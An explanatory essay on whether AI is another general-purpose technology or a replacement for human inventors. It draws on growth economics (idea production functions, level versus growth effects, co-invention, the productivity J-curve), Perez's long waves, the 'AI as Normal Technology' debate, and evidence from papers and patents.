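# Is AI another general-purpose technology, or does it replace the source of invention?

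## What is being asked, and the ideas needed to answer it

Economists call a technology general-purpose if most sectors of the economy use it, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the standard examples. Each spread over decades and changed the way people worked almost everywhere. Many economists now include artificial intelligence (AI). *AI and the Economy* (2026), for example, concludes that AI meets all three conditions.

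People remained the source of invention through steam, electricity and computers. When factory owners replaced steam-driven belts with electric motors, they got more output from each worker, and in time they redesigned the whole factory. But people still thought of, drew and tested the next machine to go into it. If that stays true with AI, the record of these earlier technologies is a good guide to what AI will do to economic growth. That is much less clear if AI systems come to think up and test inventions themselves, because people would then no longer be the source of invention.

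### Three kinds of invention

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, sort inventions by what they do to growth, with the light bulb, the electric dynamo and the microscope as their examples. (They think that generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code, resembles both the dynamo and the microscope.)

The light bulb is a single-purpose invention. Better light helped people see their work and have fewer accidents, so output per hour rose. Once every workplace had bulbs, output per hour stayed higher than it would otherwise have been, but the bulb no longer added to its growth.

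Economists call this a level effect, a one-time rise in output, as opposed to a growth effect, a lasting rise in the rate at which output grows. The two look alike while an invention is still spreading. Suppose an invention raises output per worker by 10% and takes 20 years to reach every firm. For those 20 years growth runs about half a percentage point a year faster, and an observer in year 10 could easily mistake this for a growth effect. In year 21 growth returns to its earlier rate, but output per worker stays 10% higher than it would have been without the invention.

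The dynamo, which turns mechanical energy into electricity, is a general-purpose technology, and its effect lasted longer than the light bulb's because it was many effects. Wires and motors wasted less energy than belts did, which was a level effect like the light bulb's. Factory owners then changed the layout of their buildings, because machines no longer had to stand where belts could reach them, and output rose again. Baily and colleagues describe the result as a series of overlapping light-bulb effects. Improvement in the core technology keeps the series going, because each fall in price makes new uses worthwhile. In their example, a $349 graphics chip performed 0.3 trillion operations a second in 2007 and a $299 chip performed 15.1 trillion in 2024, so the price of a given amount of computing fell by about 24% a year.

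A method of invention is a tool or procedure, such as the microscope, that makes research itself more productive and so lowers the cost of later inventions. Baily and colleagues include the DNA sequencer, but also organisations such as the scientific society and the corporate laboratory. Their example of the latter is General Electric's, dated 1900. Hybridisation in corn breeding also counts, because it gave breeders a way to make new varieties and not just one better variety.

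These labels describe what an invention does, and more than one can apply to the same invention. Printing is among the general-purpose technologies that Baily and colleagues list and also among the methods of invention, and the computer is, in effect, in both groups too. The standard definition of a general-purpose technology, from the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, also contains this overlap. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) summarises the definition as saying that progress in such a technology multiplies the productivity of research and development in the sectors that use it. A general-purpose technology therefore always has some effect on invention. The questions for AI are how large that effect is and whether people remain necessary to it.

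### Helping researchers and replacing them

A microscope makes a biologist more productive, but a laboratory with microscopes and no biologists makes no discoveries. The same is true of the telescope, the DNA sequencer and the computer as scientists have used it so far. The amount of research still depends on the number of people doing it, however good their tools are.

A machine that could do every research task would remove that dependence. A laboratory that wanted more researchers could buy them, or rent them by the hour, and would not have to wait for people to grow up and finish their doctorates. The usual term for a system of this sort is human-level AI, meaning AI that can do every cognitive task, research included, at least as well as people. (Some economic models also assume robots for the physical tasks, and it can matter a good deal whether they do.)

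Many degrees of automation lie between the microscope and an artificial scientist. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) treats microscopes, computers and the internet as partial automation, in which machines take over some research tasks and people do the rest. Jones points out that this has gone on for a century or more without a rise in US growth. This is evidence against the view that better research tools speed up growth by themselves, but it is limited. Jones adds that growth might have slowed without the tools. These tools also never did the whole of a researcher's job, so their history is not a direct test of a machine that does.

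To say what would change if a machine did the whole job, we need a measure of technology and an account of how research improves it.

### Measuring technology

Economists measure technology indirectly. They take the growth of output, subtract the part that more labour and capital explain, and call the remainder total factor productivity growth. In 1956 the economist Moses Abramovitz, quoted by Baily and colleagues, called this remainder a "measure of our ignorance" about the causes of growth.

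Jones roughly breaks down the growth in US income per person since the 1950s, which averaged about 2% a year. Rising education accounts for 0.5 percentage points, and a larger share of the population at work for 0.2. Capital grew in step with output and contributes nothing extra in his accounting. The remaining 1.3 points are total factor productivity growth, from which he separates out education, though some other measures do not. He tentatively attributes 0.3 of those points to better use of existing talent and resources, largely because employers came to discriminate less against women and Black Americans. He estimates that new ideas account for the other 1.0.

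Total factor productivity is a proxy for technology, and sometimes a poor one. It fell for two decades in Italy and Spain, though presumably neither country's technology got worse. It also depends on data that economists dispute. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares two estimates of China's total factor productivity growth in the decades after 1978. The estimate using official output figures is 3.6% a year, while the one that starts from a higher figure for 1978 output is roughly zero.

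### How research becomes growth

The idea production function is the equation that relates research effort and existing technology to the rate of new ideas. Jones writes it in this form, which leaves out a constant that only sets the units:

growth rate of ideas = R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology and R is research effort, which economists measure as the number of researchers or as research spending divided by a wage. An "idea" means a proportional improvement, so a 1% rise in productivity counts the same whether productivity started low or high.

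The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much the rate of new ideas rises when more researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number raises the rate by only about 41%, because some researchers duplicate each other's work, or because the best people were already doing research and the newcomers are less good at it.

The exponent β (beta) measures how fast new ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If β were zero, a fixed number of researchers could raise productivity by 1% every year forever. With β above zero, each 1% gain takes more research than the one before.

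Suppose β is 3.1, close to the value of about 3 that Jones gives for the US economy, and λ is 1. If technology doubles, the term A^(−β) shrinks by a factor of 2^3.1, or about 8.6, so the economy needs about 8.6 times as much research effort to keep ideas growing at the same rate. If research effort stayed fixed, growth in ideas would fall from 1% a year to about 0.12%. To keep growth steady, research effort has to grow 3.1 times as fast as technology, so 1% annual growth in ideas requires 3.1% annual growth in research effort. After about 70 years at these rates, technology has doubled and research effort is about 8.6 times what it was.

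Many older growth models assumed that β was not above zero. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) tested this assumption and found that effective research effort in the United States had risen 23-fold since the 1930s. With β at zero and λ at 1, productivity growth should also have risen 23-fold, but it stayed roughly level or declined. β varies widely by field. Jones reports a value of 0.2 for computer chips and 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans.

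An abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026) describes a study of US firms over 45 years that found rising patents per unit of research input. By that measure ideas are not getting harder to find, but β concerns proportional gains in productivity, not the number of patents. Bloom and colleagues conceded from the start that a better title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Patents are also an uneven measure of invention, since the law changes over time and most firms never file one. Both findings can be right, because researchers may produce as many patentable inventions as ever while each one has a smaller effect on the whole economy, which is what matters for growth.

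A more basic worry is whether anyone can estimate this equation well. Doing so requires matching research to the improvements it produced, which is often hopeless. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light as a case, but generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to it, and they could not assemble a research series that covered them all. Erdil and colleagues report that including measured research effort often does not improve the equation's fit to the data by a statistically significant amount. They also stress that the long-run behaviour of such models depends on the ratio λ/β. The β of 3.1 assumes that λ is 1. If λ were one half, the same steady growth would imply a β of about 1.55, and each doubling of technology would still take 8.6 times the effort. It is therefore safer to rely on the historical estimate of the ratio than on that of β alone,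 though even the ratio is rough.

### What tools and replacements do in the equation

If a research tool doubled every researcher's output overnight, the effect with λ at 1 would be the same as doubling R, and ideas that had been growing by 1% a year would grow by 2%. At first, this would look like the sustained rise in growth that Baily and colleagues credit to methods of invention. But because technology would advance faster, the difficulty of finding the next idea would also rise faster, and growth would drift back down. On Jones's figures, with β at 3, half of the extra growth would be gone after about 14 years. Technology would end up about 26% more advanced than it would otherwise have been (the cube root of 2) and grow at the old rate. So if β is anywhere near 3, a single new method of invention has a level effect, though a slow one. With β at 0.2, as in chips, losing half of the extra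 growth would take about two centuries, so the difference between a level effect and a growth effect would hardly matter to anyone alive today. A succession of ever better tools could also keep growth up for as long as the succession lasted.

Level effects can be very large. Jones attributes more than 80% of US growth since 1950 to changes that have only level effects in the long run (more schooling, a bigger share of people in research, and a better use of talent).

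The share of people who work in research can rise for a long time, but it cannot pass 100%. Once that share stops rising, research effort grows only as fast as the population. In Jones's equations, long-run growth in ideas then equals λ/β times population growth. With β at 3, λ at 1 and a population growing by 1% a year, ideas grow by a third of a percent a year, well below the growth Americans are used to. If the number of researchers shrinks, as present birth rates in rich countries suggest it eventually could, technology in the model levels off.

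A tool that helps researchers raises R once, but R's later growth still depends on births. If machines can do the research themselves, R can grow as fast as firms can build and power computers. This creates a loop in which better technology raises output, part of that output pays for more machines, and those machines do more research. Whether growth would speed up also depends on β, because the loop will run down if it adds research effort more slowly than ideas get harder to find.

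### Three views

On the continuity view, AI is the next general-purpose technology and will affect growth much as electricity and computers did. Firms will need decades to reorganise around it, output will rise through a long series of level effects, and people will still do the inventing.

On the research-tool view, AI is mainly a new method of invention, which people and institutions still direct. It may raise growth for a long time by making researchers more productive, but the supply of researchers, laboratories, trials and money still limits that growth.

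On the break view, human-level AI would replace human inventors, so research effort would grow with the supply of machines. That would change how the economy grows, and the growth rate itself might keep rising.

These views are largely compatible. Baily and colleagues more or less hold both the continuity view and the research-tool view, and they add that generative AI can be a general-purpose technology and a method of invention without ever reaching human level. The break view is about what happens if AI does reach that level. An economist could consistently expect AI to spread like electricity for twenty years, be a useful research tool during that time, and then replace scientists. The disagreement is over whether AI will replace scientists, and whether growth would depart from its old pattern if it did.

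Part of that conflict is about history. Printing and the computer were methods of invention as well as general-purpose technologies, so their effect on growth matters. It also matters whether the pattern of growth has ever changed before, because a precedent would make another break easier to believe. Another part is about whether machine research effort can grow fast enough to overcome a β that may be around 3. The last part is about tasks that AI might not be able to do. If invention also needs experiments that take years, or permissions that only people can give, those tasks could slow invention overall, however fast everything else becomes.

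The remaining questions are empirical, since we can observe how much of the work of invention AI systems already do and how quickly firms are adopting them. If people still choose the problems and check the results, and if adoption looks like that of earlier technologies, the continuity and research-tool views describe the present well. Someone who holds the break view could accept both points and still expect the pattern to end. Evidence about how quickly the human share of research is shrinking therefore matters more here than evidence about today's AI.

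## The view that AI is the next general-purpose technology

Economists and historians who hold the continuity view draw on two older theories. Long-wave theory holds that a new group of technologies remakes the economy about every half-century. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's theory describes how a general-purpose technology and the firms that use it improve each other. Writers on AI often treat the two as one theory, but the second does not depend on the first and has much better evidence.

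### Long waves

In the 1920s the Russian economist Nikolai Kondratiev argued that capitalist economies go through cycles of roughly 50 years, which he saw in prices, wages, interest rates and some figures for output. Ayres, in *Technological Transformations and Long Waves* (1989), notes that the economist W. S. Jevons had already described such cycles in the nineteenth century and cited still earlier articles.

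Kondratiev described the cycles better than he explained them. In 1939, Joseph Schumpeter attributed them to innovations coming in clusters. He argued that once a few entrepreneurs show that a new technology is profitable, many others copy them and look for related uses. Their investment produces a boom. Competition then eliminates the profits, firms that depend on older methods fail, and the economy stagnates until the next cluster arrives. The railways were one of his main examples.

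The economist Carlota Perez turned this into a sequence of historical stages. Her *What Is AI's Place in History?* (2024) lists five technological revolutions: the industrial revolution from the 1770s; steam and railways from the 1830s; steel, electricity and heavy engineering from the 1870s; oil, cars and mass production from the 1910s; and information and communications technology from the 1970s. Each is a group of connected technologies that share a new infrastructure and some cheap input, often a source of energy.

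Technology Magazine's *What is Carlota Perez's deployment framework?* (2026) summarises the two halves of a revolution in this scheme, which together take 50 to 60 years. During installation, speculators pay for the new infrastructure, asset prices form a bubble and inequality grows. A financial crash follows, and governments respond with new rules and institutions. During deployment, the technology spreads to the rest of the economy, and growth is broad and fairly stable. Perez's fullest example is mass production, which began with Henry Ford's assembly line in 1913, went through its crisis in the 1930s and reached full deployment between 1945 and 1971. She thinks institutions have to bring deployment about, as the welfare state and the post-war financial system did for mass production, and that digital technology needs institutions on that scale today.

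Perez considers AI part of the revolution that began with the microprocessor in the 1970s, because AI depends on the internet and the internet depends on microprocessors. In her words, "a revolutionary technology is not the same thing as a technological revolution". Her closest parallel is plastics, which arrived in the 1930s, midway through the age of mass production. Plastics entered almost every industry, made many skills obsolete and ruined several countries that exported natural materials, but Perez still counts them as one component of a revolution already under way. She gave Wladawsky-Berger (2025) the same answer about AI a few years before her article.

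Perez thinks AI could still help to start a sixth revolution, together with biotechnology and new materials. Some technologies that appear midway through one revolution become central to the next, as cheap steel did after the 1860s. She also treats electricity as part of the age of steel, since generators and long-distance cables needed cheap steel. Her view that AI is not a new revolution is therefore compatible with AI being as important as electricity.

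Her scheme is less useful for predicting what comes next. A revolution that began in 1971 and lasts 50 to 60 years should end between 2021 and 2031. In *Second Machine Age or Fifth Technological Revolution?*, Perez (2017) asked whether the economy had reached the turning point of the fifth revolution, and in 2024 she still placed it on the threshold of a golden age. She acknowledges that this revolution has lasted much longer than the others. But AI arrived about when a sixth revolution was due, and Burnett, in *Understanding Technological Revolutions*, a newsletter essay sympathetic to her framework, takes AI to be the core of a new one. The dates fit both views. If Perez is right, the economy should be near the start of a long and fairly calm period of growth, whereas if Burnett is right, it is in the speculative phase, with a crash still to come.

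It isn't clear that long waves exist in the data. At 50 years each, there have been about five since the 1770s, which is too few to tell a regular cycle from a handful of unrelated booms. Kondratiev also smoothed his figures with nine-year averages, and in 1927 Eugen Slutsky showed that averaging random numbers can produce convincing waves. Later statistical tests have given conflicting results, and the evidence has generally been better for prices than for output, the relevant measure here. The statistical objection doesn't apply to Perez's account, because her claim is about the order of the stages and doesn't require a regular cycle. But without a regular cycle, nobody can use her account to predict when the next stage will begin.

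### How a core technology and its users improve each other

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's 1995 theory explains why inventions cluster without assuming a fixed period. In *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb describe the mechanism as a feedback loop between the industry that makes the core technology and the industries that use it.

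For example, when a chip maker makes chips faster and cheaper, it becomes worthwhile for banks, car makers and hospitals to develop products and ways of working that would have cost too much before. Economists call this co-invention, and it includes new job descriptions and new management as well as new software. The new uses increase demand for chips, and the higher sales give the chip maker the money and motive for more research. That research leads to better chips, which start the process again.

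Agrawal and colleagues point out that the loop works against diminishing returns. Research effort R in the idea production function can keep growing because each round of new uses helps pay for it, and this growth offsets some of the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. This is how chip research could go on for so long. It also means that economists cannot judge a general-purpose technology by its first uses, because most of the benefit comes from later inventions.

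The loop can also fail to start. Bresnahan (2010), in *Generality, Recombination and Re-Use*, analyses the case of two inventions that are worth more together than apart, such as a core technology and its first application. In slightly simplified form, and with s for the share, each inventor expects to earn

V × s × K − r

where V is the value of the two inventions together, s is the share of that value which this inventor can keep, K is the probability, as far as this inventor knows, that the other invention will also appear, and r is the cost of the research.

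Suppose two inventions cost 70 each and are worth 200 together but nothing alone. Society would gain 60 from having both. But customers and imitators usually get a good part of an invention's value. If they get 40% and the inventors split the rest equally, each inventor would receive 60, which is less than the cost, so neither invests. Stronger patents might raise each inventor's share to 45%, or 90, which covers the cost. But an inventor who sees only an even chance that the other will invest expects to receive 45 and still doesn't invest, even though both would profit if both did.

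The two sides therefore tend to invest too little. Each pays the whole cost of its own research but receives only part of the benefit, and it may not know what the other side could do. A chip designer has little idea what a hospital might invent if chips were ten times better. Bresnahan studied the history of computers in office work and concluded that people rarely planned a general-purpose technology in advance, because such knowledge about other industries was too scarce. It usually helped when somebody built a product for one purpose and sold it, because other people could then see it and think of further uses, and the makers could see what customers wanted.

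A public chatbot probably makes this part easier than it was with earlier technologies. A nurse or an accountant can find out in an afternoon what the system can do, and the developer can see what they try to do with it. The problem of shares remains, because a hospital that works out how to use AI safely bears the full cost, while much of the benefit goes to the AI company and to other hospitals that copy it.

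Because co-invention is costly, it happens first where it costs less or brings a large benefit. Agrawal and colleagues cite a study of 86,879 US business establishments in 2000. Establishments in big cities were more likely to adopt complicated internet applications, which needed experts to install them. Those in small towns and rural areas were somewhat more likely to adopt email and web browsing, which needed little expertise and were more useful to people far from their customers. Where the internet spread therefore depended on how it was used. Agrawal and colleagues think of AI as a fall in the cost of prediction, which they define broadly as filling in missing information. They cite Bresnahan's view in 2020 that only the big technology companies had gained much from AI. Google, Facebook and Amazon already had the data, and their ways of working were easy to change. He was writing before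 generative AI spread, but his explanation for the delay elsewhere still seems a good one.

### Why measured productivity can fall first

Co-invention takes time and money, and national statistics mostly omit what it produces. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson derived the productivity J-curve from these two facts in 2021. When firms adopt a new technology, their measured productivity first falls and later rises above its starting point, forming a J on a graph.

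Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each of whom produces one unit of measured output a year. The firm buys AI software, and for two years ten of the workers clean up its data, retrain their colleagues and redesign how work passes between departments. Measured output falls to 90 units a year, and because the firm still employs 100 people, its measured productivity falls by 10%. The firm is in fact as productive as before, but a tenth of its effort goes into improving its organisation, which the figures don't count as output.

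In the third year the ten go back to their old jobs. Suppose the 20 units of work that went into the reorganisation now yield 25% a year, or five units. Measured output is 105, 5% more than at the start and almost 17% more than the year before. A statistician who never saw the investment will record a burst of technological progress, but the firm is earning a return on two years of earlier work. By the end of the sixth year the firm has earned back the 20 units it gave up. Measured productivity growth was too low during the reorganisation and too high when the benefits arrived.

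Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson found this pattern when they compared investment in information technology with productivity across firms in many industries, and they attribute the early fall to such unmeasured investment. The delay can be long for a whole economy because firms start at different times. David (1990), comparing the computer with the dynamo, cites an estimate that only 10% of the world's businesses were using computers two decades after the first microprocessor.

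The J-curve is sometimes used too freely in discussions of AI. We would expect weak productivity figures if firms were reorganising, but also if the technology were not much use. To tell the two cases apart, an economist needs direct evidence that firms are investing in reorganisation, such as hours of retraining or spending on custom software. Some adopters also never reach the upward part of the curve. Agrawal and colleagues report a study of electronic medical records in which hospitals without a good local supply of health-technology workers still had substantially higher costs six years after adoption, with little benefit.

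Technology alone may not explain the later rise either. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright compare the United States with Britain to show that conditions in each country, as well as technology, mattered to the productivity surge of the 1920s, which followed the spread of electric power.

The continuity view has fairly modest implications for growth. AI might replace older technologies as the main source of improvement and keep US growth near its usual 2% a year, without ever making it faster than before.

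### AI as normal technology

The best-known current case for the continuity view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they expect it to change the economy over decades, through the same steps as earlier technologies. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word does not mean minor.

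The argument depends on separating invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Invention here means developing new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation means developing products that use those methods. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which use spreads, and it may require new laws and changes to how firms are organized. Progress at one step does not bring equal progress at the next, and each step has its own sources of delay.

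*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, lists herding under methods, meaning that researchers tend to crowd into the same approach. Narayanan also thinks that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing. If so, its learning depends on people using it, and slow adoption would slow invention too.

Products take a long time to develop because capable models are often unreliable. A model can pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions. According to Prospect's account of the argument, self-driving cars took decades largely because of the number of unusual situations on real roads. Prospect also cites software for predicting sepsis and other conditions, which often failed once hospitals used it.

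People then have to learn to use the products. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up from September 2025, reports that almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. The last step is usually the hardest, because many people have to agree. US air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone involved can see the drawbacks.

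The follow-up adds an argument that I think the first essay needed. AI is entering an economy that computers have already changed. The easy gains have mostly been made, so the bottleneck in a job is often a regulation or some other outside constraint, rather than the part that AI speeds up. In law and scientific research, faster work may also feed an arms race in which both sides write more and nobody is better off.

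Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change even if AI itself improves fast, so neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's confidence in their view. Their position is consistent but hard to test in the short run. Their best evidence is a five-year forecast of AI that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. They consider its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" and those about social effects mostly wrong, as Kokotajlo has conceded. One forecast is weak evidence, but this result is what we would expect if AI's capabilities and its social effects were only loosely connected.

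### Replies

Kokotajlo also co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published two weeks before the essay. In the scenario, AI companies use AI to automate their own research and reach superintelligence within a few years. Scott Alexander, another of its writers, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor at length. He was surprised that they hardly mentioned recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, because he thinks the whole disagreement depends on it.

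They replied in the follow-up that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the system, so a better design cannot remove them. Narayanan similarly told O'Reilly that even with self-improvement, AI would spread the way earlier technologies did. But in a footnote to the follow-up, they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

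The reply is convincing about hospitals but much less so about AI research. An AI company that builds a better research system can start using it the same day. It has no patients to protect and no law to wait for, and its staff are as skilled with AI as anyone. The delays in adoption and diffusion are therefore shortest in the industry where Alexander expects the acceleration to begin. For AI research, the reply depends mainly on the delay in methods, particularly the claim that AI must learn from real-world use.

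Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, and Narayanan discuss that claim in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Cotra restates it as saying that a travel-booking agent has to meet real failures to learn from them. Collecting those failures takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime. *Lab vs. Life*, a critique of the essay, considers the consequence that each advance in AI would have to wait until people had widely adopted the previous one. It also mentions that an AI that became superhuman at programming might avoid this delay by acquiring general skills that carried over to other fields with little further feedback. Nobody has settled whether skills transfer that well. Programming and mathematics are favourable cases because a computer can check many of the answers, which it can't do for a drug trial.

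Both sides could be partly right. AI research might speed up sharply while the rest of the economy takes decades to use the results. Economic growth would then still look normal long after people had stopped being the main source of invention in AI.

Alexander also disputed a more basic point, whether there is much room above human ability. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander objected that evolution on the savanna never selected for accurate forecasts, so there is no reason to think humans are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability is not fixed by biology, because it includes our tools, and that AI is one of those tools, so better AI also improves the human side of the comparison. This is a fair answer about how well people with AI can forecast,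 but it does not show how much the people still contribute, which is what matters for invention.

Other critics think the word "normal" hides how much Narayanan and Kapoor concede. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* discusses an interview in which Narayanan describes company heads who hand most of their big decisions to AI advisers. The post argues that a system that could do this would be close to artificial general intelligence, whatever we called it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) adds that a change can be slow, as industrialisation was, and still be different in kind from earlier ones.

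Narayanan and Kapoor partly anticipate this. They do not claim that progress stops at the world they describe, and they say they do not know what comes after it. They point out that at the start of the Industrial Revolution, it would have been useful to think about an industrial economy but futile to try to predict electricity. Their version of the continuity view therefore covers the next few decades, and the break view could still describe what follows.

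### Is the category any use?

Some scholars doubt the concept of a general-purpose technology. The economic historian Alexander Field argued in 2008 that economic history does not need it. One problem is that the criteria are loose. *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?* (Vannuccini and Prytkova, 2021) lists carbon nanotubes, 3D printing and a technique for recombining DNA among the technologies that researchers have proposed. If all of these belong in the same category as steam and electricity, calling AI a general-purpose technology tells us little about how much it will affect growth. Agrawal and colleagues left AI's own status open, allowing that it might be a new general-purpose technology, an extension of information technology, an aspect of data science, or not a general-purpose technology at all.

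This objection is a bigger problem for the label "general-purpose technology" than for the theory. Researchers can study particular firms to learn whether the industries using a technology have to invent their own complements, and how long that takes, without deciding which inventions qualify.

Vannuccini and Prytkova accept that general-purpose technologies exist but deny that AI is one. They argue that AI had many uses but was not widely used. In a US survey covering 2017, 2.8% of firms were using or testing machine learning, and in 2019 no sector had more than 2.4% of its job advertisements in AI. These figures predate ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence about AI in 2026. Vannuccini and Prytkova also argue that AI is not essential, because firms could go back to older methods without much harm. But a factory owner in 1900 could also have gone back to steam, and electricity became essential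 only after people had rebuilt factories and cities around it.

Their alternative, which has held up better, is to regard AI as a large technical system, a network of equipment, firms and rules that develop together, like the telephone network. AI needs algorithms, computing power and data, and each comes from a different industry that advances at its own pace. A self-driving car needs more accurate algorithms and chips that use less of its battery. Medical AI needs algorithms that doctors can understand and patient data that privacy law may protect. Improvement therefore comes in bursts, when several parts are ready at once. Delays also tend to arise among AI's producers, who have to obtain data, chips and skilled staff, whereas in the J-curve they arise among its users.

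AI can be both a general-purpose technology and a large technical system. The historian Thomas Hughes developed the idea of a large technical system largely from the history of electric power, which is also a common example of a general-purpose technology. Viewing AI as a system mostly adds another reason to expect its effect on growth to be delayed, since a shortage in any one part can hold back the rest.

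Vannuccini and Prytkova's most important objection is that AI can do more than an ordinary general-purpose technology, which makes invention more rewarding for people in other industries but leaves the inventing to them. AI can take part in inventing, for instance by searching through more combinations of existing knowledge than a person could read about. They conclude that it is closer to a method of invention.

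## The view that AI is a new research tool that people still direct

The idea of a method of invention is much older than AI. In 1925 the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead wrote that the greatest invention of the nineteenth century was the method of invention. He meant the organisation of people more than any machine. German universities and technical schools trained professional researchers in large numbers, so progress no longer depended on an occasional genius.

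The standard example of the idea comes from the economist Zvi Griliches's 1957 study of hybrid corn. Breeders fertilise corn with its own pollen for several generations to get pure but weak lines. They cross two pairs of these lines, then cross the offspring of one pair with the offspring of the other. The resulting seed yields more than ordinary corn. But a hybrid that does well in Iowa may do badly in Alabama, so breeders had to repeat the work for each region, and Alabama's farmers got suitable hybrids years after Iowa's did. Griliches therefore regarded hybrid corn as a method of making inventions, and each local variety as a separate invention.

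Such a procedure can be worth much more than any one of its products. Suppose a better variety is worth 50 to the farmers of one region but costs 70 to breed, so nobody breeds it. If a new method cuts the cost to 20, the region gains 30, and a hundred similar regions together gain 3,000, all from varieties that would not otherwise exist.

A method can also change which problems researchers think are worth attempting. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 2019) gives the example of optical lenses. Lenses were useful in spectacles, but they had a larger effect through microscopes and telescopes, which let scientists study things nobody had seen before. The inventor of a research tool, like the maker of a general-purpose technology, usually collects only part of the value the tool creates. Strong patents can also let the tool's owner hold up later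 researchers.

### Early evidence from papers and patents

Cockburn and colleagues asked which kinds of AI, if any, were both a general-purpose technology and a method of invention. They divided the field into three branches. Symbolic systems manipulate symbols using rules that programmers write. Robotics deals with machines that sense and act. The learning branch includes neural networks, which make predictions, compare them with actual results and adjust their own settings to reduce the error. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers.

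In their classification, an industrial robot in a car factory is neither a general-purpose technology nor a method of invention. Robots that respond to their surroundings, such as self-driving cars, might become a general-purpose technology, but they do little to help people invent. Software for analysing brain scans is a method of invention with few uses outside brain research. Only deep learning seemed likely to be both a general-purpose technology and a method of invention.

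To test this, they collected 95,840 papers published between 1990 and 2015 and 13,615 US patents granted between 1990 and 2014, and sorted them by keyword. After 2009, the number of papers applying learning methods outside computer science more than doubled in seven years, reaching just under half of all AI papers. Between 2004–2006 and 2013–2015, the number of learning papers rose by 123% in medicine and 258% in neuroscience, but by only 18% in computer science. The shift was only faint in patents, and robotics still had the most patents in 2014.

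The keywords were crude. "Computer vision" counted as robotics and "natural language processing" as symbolic systems, although deep learning has since taken over both, so the figures may understate its growth. A bigger limitation is that the papers are evidence only of scientists in many fields using the technique. Wide use is one of the tests for a general-purpose technology, but a method of invention has to make research more productive, and a count of papers by topic can't measure productivity. Cockburn and colleagues claimed direct support only for the hypothesis about general-purpose technologies and called their analysis preliminary.

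They also expected people to keep an important role. In their example, a deep learning system finds the double helix of DNA in X-ray data at very little cost, but somebody who knows more biology would probably still have to notice that the structure explains how living things pass on their genes. But they thought laboratories would spend less on skilled researchers and more on AI, and that this might "break science" in some fields by removing the career ladder that makes long training worthwhile.

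### The verdict on generative AI

Baily and colleagues applied the same two labels to generative AI in 2025. They found the clearest evidence for continued improvement, one of the three conditions for a general-purpose technology. Better algorithms, for example, had halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months. Generative AI had also led to further inventions, including coding assistants and software that connects AI models to robots. Wide adoption was the hardest condition to establish, because many workers used generative AI but few firms outside the large corporations had adopted it. They still called the overall case compelling.

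As a method of invention, generative AI had to offer researchers something beyond what older machine learning already did. Baily and colleagues looked for this in four parts of research:

- In observation, it can fill in missing parts of a telescope image.
- In analysis, it can measure attitudes across huge collections of text.
- In organisation, it can help to build "digital twins", software copies of physical systems, which may let a laboratory do without some animal tests.
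- In communication, it can draft grant applications and literature reviews, although they leave open whether this saves time once somebody has checked the drafts.

They concluded that there is a strong case that generative AI is a method of invention. Their examples make this plausible, but their broader indicators are weaker than that conclusion implies. One indicator is a surge in AI patents, which they link to generative AI becoming practical. But by their own account, patents had reached the new level by 2019, three years before ChatGPT. AI patents also measure research about AI, not its use in other research.

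Another indicator is that about 60 public companies a quarter mentioned AI in connection with research when they reported earnings. But executives have a reason to mention AI to investors, and in one of the two examples the company only predicted that AI would spread to biology, perhaps in five years or more.

Data from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, are more informative. Scientists made up 0.9% of US employment but an estimated 6.4% of Claude's use. Tasks that Baily and colleagues associate with scientific discovery made up only 0.9% of all use, so scientists seem to have used Claude mostly for other things, such as programming.

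None of these indicators measures whether research became more productive. As evidence of that, early versions of the paper cited a 2024 study by Toner-Rodgers, which reported that AI greatly sped up the discovery of new materials. Baily and colleagues removed it after Toner-Rodgers's own institution and prominent researchers questioned whether it was true, and they acknowledged that credible evidence was still needed. Their 2025 conclusion was therefore mostly a judgement about what kind of technology generative AI is. They expected it to make a noteworthy contribution to productivity but thought a wide range of outcomes was possible.

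### Searching among combinations of ideas

Economists have also tried to explain how AI could make discovery easier. Many start from the economist Martin Weitzman's view that new ideas are combinations of old ones. Thomas Edison, for instance, got the idea of electric lighting for homes by combining his light bulb with the existing system for distributing gas.

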